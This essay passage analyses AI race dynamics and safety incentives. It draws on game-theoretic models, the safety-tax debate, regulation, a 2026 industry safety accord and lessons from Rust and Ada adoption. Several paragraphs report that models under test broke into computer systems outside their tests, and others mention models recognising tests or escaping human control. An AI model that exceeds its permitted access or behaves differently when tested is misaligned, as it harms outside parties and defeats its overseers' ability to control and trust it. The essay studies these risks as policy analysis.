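Suppose company A has a capability of 0.9, company B has 0.6, and their enmity is 0.6, so each values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.4. Both know these numbers. If A chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.4. By choosing a level just under 0.4, B would have almost a 40% chance of success, with an expected value of about 0.4. If B let A win, it would have a 70% chance of an outcome it values at 0.4, for an expected value of 0.28. So B would cut its safety and win.

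To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.5, which raises its score to 0.4. B could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which is worth no more to B than letting A win. So A builds its AI first, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If A chose complete safety and B let it win, the expected value would double for both companies, from 0.5 to 1 for A and from 0.2 to 0.4 for B. But B could then overtake A by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, which would be worth more to B than 0.4.

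### More rivals and more information

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.6:

| Capabilities that each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even its own | 17% | 67% |
| Only its own | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% |

Information raises the risk because it tells teams when cutting safety would pay. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually make the gap between the top two smaller. Even when teams know nothing, each of five is less likely to win than each of two, so it has less to lose by being reckless. (More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to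 win.)

Information looks less harmful in later models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other does. They race if the danger is low, and each holds back out of self-interest if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to maintain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

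The models reach different conclusions because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so their situation seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they keep their strongest AI models private for months, which can make it harder for rivals to respond. Openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a firm that stops can't restart. Firms with moderate trust in each other may each wait for the other to stop first, and faster detection can make waiting more attractive.

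There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent did, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The effect of being behind was fairly weak and depended on the player's previous move. In the experiment, the risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

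### When safety also improves the product

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety purely as a handicap. Their model is easy to extend to safety that also improves the product. Suppose extra customers or faster development make up for part of what safety costs, so that a full unit of safety lowers a team's score by t instead of 1. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by t times the enmity. With an enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster is:

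| Net cost of safety (t) | A leads by 0.3 | A leads by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |
| Zero or negative | 0% | 0% |

If the leading company is far ahead, halving the cost of safety removes the danger. In a close race, halving it achieves little, and the cost has to fall almost to zero before the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead. If safety costs nothing or helps a company win, neither company gains by cutting safety, however much they dislike each other.

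This is the best theoretical argument for research that makes safety cheap, but the model includes only one kind of safety. InstructGPT's training gave customers more accurate answers that followed their instructions, but it did much less to protect other people. A company could have a negative t for the safety its customers notice and a large positive t for preventing a disaster.

### A tax that changes as AI improves

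The cost of safety, or "safety tax", may also change as AI becomes more capable (*Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt, 2024). In a companion post, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt expects the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe to be low for early AI that is about as good as people at research and planning, because such a system would struggle to build its own power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. The tax would be highest for mildly to moderately superhuman AI. It would then fall for much stronger systems, because people and AI would have worked out general methods for making them safe by the time they arrive.

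The safety tax depends heavily on which research AI automates first, because faster safety research lowers it and faster capability research raises it. Cotton-Barratt suspects, without much confidence, that capability research will be easier to automate early, because gains in test scores are easier to measure than gains in safety. A commenter, Will Aldred, doubted that advanced AI would be good at the philosophical judgement that safety work may need, and noted that a leading model of the time had improved most in subjects with clear right answers.

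If Cotton-Barratt is right, a low or negative safety tax on today's products is weak evidence about the tax during the most dangerous period. Companies could get used to a low tax and then face a high one when the race is closest. They would need to agree beforehand on how to share it.

### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model three companies advancing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms every human expert. If all three race, this takes 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing each company uses for capability research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

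If only one company follows the rule, its rivals cut this research from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would bring. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier. In the adoption condition, s is well below 1, as it is for a software vendor whose customers bear most of the losses.

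In Gan's model, when every company spends 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the companies also race faster, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The size of these effects depends on the assumptions. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain than the rule brings at 75%.

One surprising result of the model is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

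### Laws that officials can only partly check

The law already requires some safety work from developers of the most capable AI models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required them to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

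Officials can easily check whether a company has published a framework and, with more work, whether the company followed it. It is much harder for them to judge whether the framework is good enough, because it covers models that nobody has built yet. The Pentagon's officials lacked the expertise to judge Ada waivers, but they could at least recognise Ada code, whereas a regulator has no comparable way to recognise an aligned model.

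The fines also differ in their likely effect. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million, which might exceed the cost of a safety measure. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company that expected to lose its lead if it delayed by a few weeks, though bad publicity might matter.

### Auditors without an agreed standard

On September 29, 2026, NVIDIA and five leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) made a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, create an internal team to check those controls, appoint an independent outside auditor, and form an independent board committee to oversee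 the results.

Certifiers created demand for SPARK because they could keep an aircraft grounded and had a detailed standard for judging the evidence. The accord gives an AI auditor no power to stop a release, and the companies haven't yet agreed on the standards they promised to develop. An auditor can confirm that a monitoring system is running, but has no accepted way to show that a model won't pursue aims of its own.

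An audit could still have commercial value. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a race model in which companies divide spending between safety and performance. The summary suggests that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better than general subsidies. This resembles Dave Wood's proposal to give bids that used Ada a 20% advantage. NVIDIA's customers also rewarded it for SPARK proofs, but they could see the proofs. As Gan points out, the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so customers may have nothing to compare.

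### After the incidents of 2026

The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside the tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

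The four layers of control resemble the security programme that Microsoft set up after worms attacked its software. But Microsoft stopped development for its 2002 review and later made a security review a condition of release. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. It may still lower the risk somewhat if it leads companies to do more safety work.

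Companies have also made changes on their own. Basu reports that OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic delayed its next model, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If so, warnings alone were not enough to make OpenAI act, much as Microsoft acted only after worms had hit its customers.

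A crisis changes a company's calculation most when the company has to pay for it. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that one such attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A win for California could make every developer bear a larger share (s) of the damage it causes. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 10% of it, however strict the law.

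### AI that does safety work

Automation made it practical to check Windows drivers, and AI already automates some safety work on other AI. Anthropic's misuse filters, for example, are AI systems. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations and a third grades the results. Such a tool can try far more situations than human testers could.

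Like other tests, these can find bad behaviour but can't show that there is none. A proof checker catches an AI's mistakes in a proof, but an AI model that grades another model's behaviour may make the same mistakes as that model. Alignment research has no equivalent of the proof checker, so people have to judge whether an AI's safety proposal is good. This is one reason to take seriously Cotton-Barratt's worry that safety research will be automated late.

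### Customers who pay for reliability

Commercial gain is probably the strongest motive for AI companies today. A business that lets an AI agent edit its files will pay for one that follows instructions and doesn't delete anything it wasn't told to, whether or not the business cares about AI risk. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the White House meeting that "Safety is how trust is earned", although he was speaking as a seller.

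The incidents involved a different kind of safety. When a model under test breaks into a stranger's computer, the company's customers may not notice any difference in the product. Investors also don't seem to demand that a company remove the largest risks before it grows. According to Basu, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

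### The case for optimism

The histories give some reason to expect that companies will adopt AI safety methods once the methods also bring other benefits. Amazon's engineers were more willing to use formal methods because these led to faster software, and Google found that code changes written in Rust needed less review, so neither company had to choose between safety and speed.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that AI companies have already adopted alignment methods because they make models more useful. Its main example is training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. All the leading companies adopted it, including some that seemed to care little about alignment, because their models would otherwise have been less useful. The post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that such training made large models more capable but made models with fewer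 than about 10 billion parameters less capable. If the benefit grows with a model's size, the strongest companies have the most reason to use the method.

Companies can respond only to gains they know about, so *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* proposes looking for safety methods that also bring commercial gains and telling companies about them. Google, for example, didn't know that Rust would speed up its code reviews until after it had adopted the language.

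Some expensive methods might also be affordable if companies used them sparingly. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) suggests reserving costly, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If such an agent cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one, using it for every task would raise costs by 1,900%, but using it for 1% of tasks would raise them by only 19%. Chromium's engineers made a similar choice when they rewrote the parts of the browser that read data from any website and left most of the rest alone. However, dangerous tasks are hard to recognise in advance, since an agent might do something harmful during a task that looked routine.

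Readers of *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised several objections. One argued that training on human feedback rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness. A company that rewarded only helpfulness might get an even more capable model, in which case training for harmlessness would still reduce capability. Another pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while safe versions of very powerful AI remained harder to build than dangerous ones. A third said that training on human feedback teaches models to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, and so hides failures instead of fixing them.

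The post's defenders replied that without such training, current models would tell anyone who asked how to make weapons. They agreed the method was imperfect and probably wouldn't work for much stronger systems, and hoped researchers would find better methods with the same commercial appeal. That hope is reasonable, but the evidence so far is mostly about usefulness and preventing misuse, with very little about AI that pursues its own aims.

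### The case that the histories mislead

Memory safety is easy to define, and a compiler can check most of it. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI model doing what people intend, or a tool that could check a model's billions of parameters against one. Rust spread because its designers had solved a technical problem, and companies then had to decide whether to use the solution. The technical problem of alignment may still be unsolved. If so, better incentives to adopt a solution won't be enough.

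Memory safety is only a small, checkable part of what people want from software, and AI systems have such parts too. Engineers can state that an agent must not reach the internet or change its own monitoring, and can use the tools from the earlier histories to check the software that enforces those rules. This is probably the most direct lesson. But this approach protects people only from actions the software can block, so a model that must give advice to be useful can still give harmful advice.

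Software makers have also relied on repairing their mistakes. Microsoft could patch the flaw that a worm had exploited, and the worm gave it a reason to improve. AI companies were likewise able to investigate the AI incidents of 2026 and add controls. They might not have that chance if a system escaped human control. A crisis can improve safety only if people survive it and keep control, so small early failures may be useful warnings if companies disclose them and change what they do.

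AI companies may also have less time to adopt safety methods. Rust took nine years to reach a stable version, and ten more passed before Linux's maintainers stopped treating it as an experiment. The race in Gan's model lasts 18 months. AI could make adoption much faster, as it did when Bun moved to Rust in 11 days, but Bun's engineers were adopting a language that others had spent many years developing. AI companies may have to develop a safety method and adopt it in the same short period, and their success would depend heavily on how well AI can do safety research.

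A company can also seem safe without being safe. Rust's compiler rejects a faulty program whatever the programmer claims about it, whereas outsiders usually judge an AI company by its own reports and a limited number of tests. If customers and officials reward the appearance of safety, a company under pressure may spend its money on appearing safe. Giving outside evaluators access and requiring companies to report incidents both make this harder. After the NSA published Tokeneer, outsiders found errors that the original team had missed. AI companies can't easily publish their models in the same way, because anyone who obtained a model's parameters could remove its safety training.

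Finally, a few weeks may decide a race. In Armstrong's model, a company that is barely ahead can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead. A counterargument is that companies can hold back together if they all believe the danger is great. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit either company to anything, but they suggest that at least two leading companies see the problem as one of coordination, which an outside rule could help to solve.

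### What resembles Rust and what resembles Ada

| AI practice | Closest parallel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Rust | Customers prefer the result, so the company keeps the gain |
| Misuse filters that fully check only suspicious exchanges | Rust | They cost little and fit into an existing product |
| Very safe agents for the riskiest tasks | Rust | A company can start with a few tasks |
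| Safety frameworks required by law | Ada under orders | Officials can check the document more easily than the safety |
| The accord's controls and audits | Ada under orders | Companies face no penalty for doing them badly |
| Testing a model for hidden aims | None | Ordinary software doesn't learn to recognise a test |
| Slowing development for safety | None | The benefit depends on what rivals do |

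AI rules need not always resemble the Pentagon's Ada mandate. Microsoft's rule worked much better than the Pentagon's because a central team took part in each project and management saw the results before release. An AI law could similarly require outside evaluators to be present during development and allow a regulator to delay a release. Officials would still need a good way to decide what is safe enough.

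The lessons are hardest to apply to slowing down AI development. When Google wrote new Android code in Rust, Android became safer whether or not Apple did the same. A vendor that kept using C put its own customers at risk but didn't make Android less safe. An AI company that pauses achieves much less if its rivals continue, because a disaster at any one of them could harm everyone.
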